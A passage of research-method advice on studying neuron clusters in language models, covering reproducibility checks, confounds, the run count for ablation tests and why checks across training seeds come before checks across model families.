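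The first three checks do not use set B. If two runs on the same tokens disagree, the team should correct the method before collecting new tokens. At this stage, the team should also check whether the clusters merely follow layers or firing rates, and whether a randomly initialised model produces them too. The team can then freeze the analysis and run it once on new tokens.

Switching clusters off is only necessary if the claim is about what the neurons do, not just when they are active. With $K$ clusters and $M$ random sets for each, the test takes $K(M+1)+1$ runs over the test text, including one with no changes. With 20 random sets per cluster, three clusters take 64 runs and 64 clusters take 1,345. For a claim about a trend, the team could test only the first and last clusters, which takes 43 runs.

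Other training seeds are a better first check than other model families because they change less about the model. If a trend disappears in a different family, the cause could be the architecture, the training data or the random initial weights, whereas another copy of the same model differs only in its training run. Where copies already exist, this check need not take much computing power. Trott ran all 36 Pythia models on a 2022 laptop.
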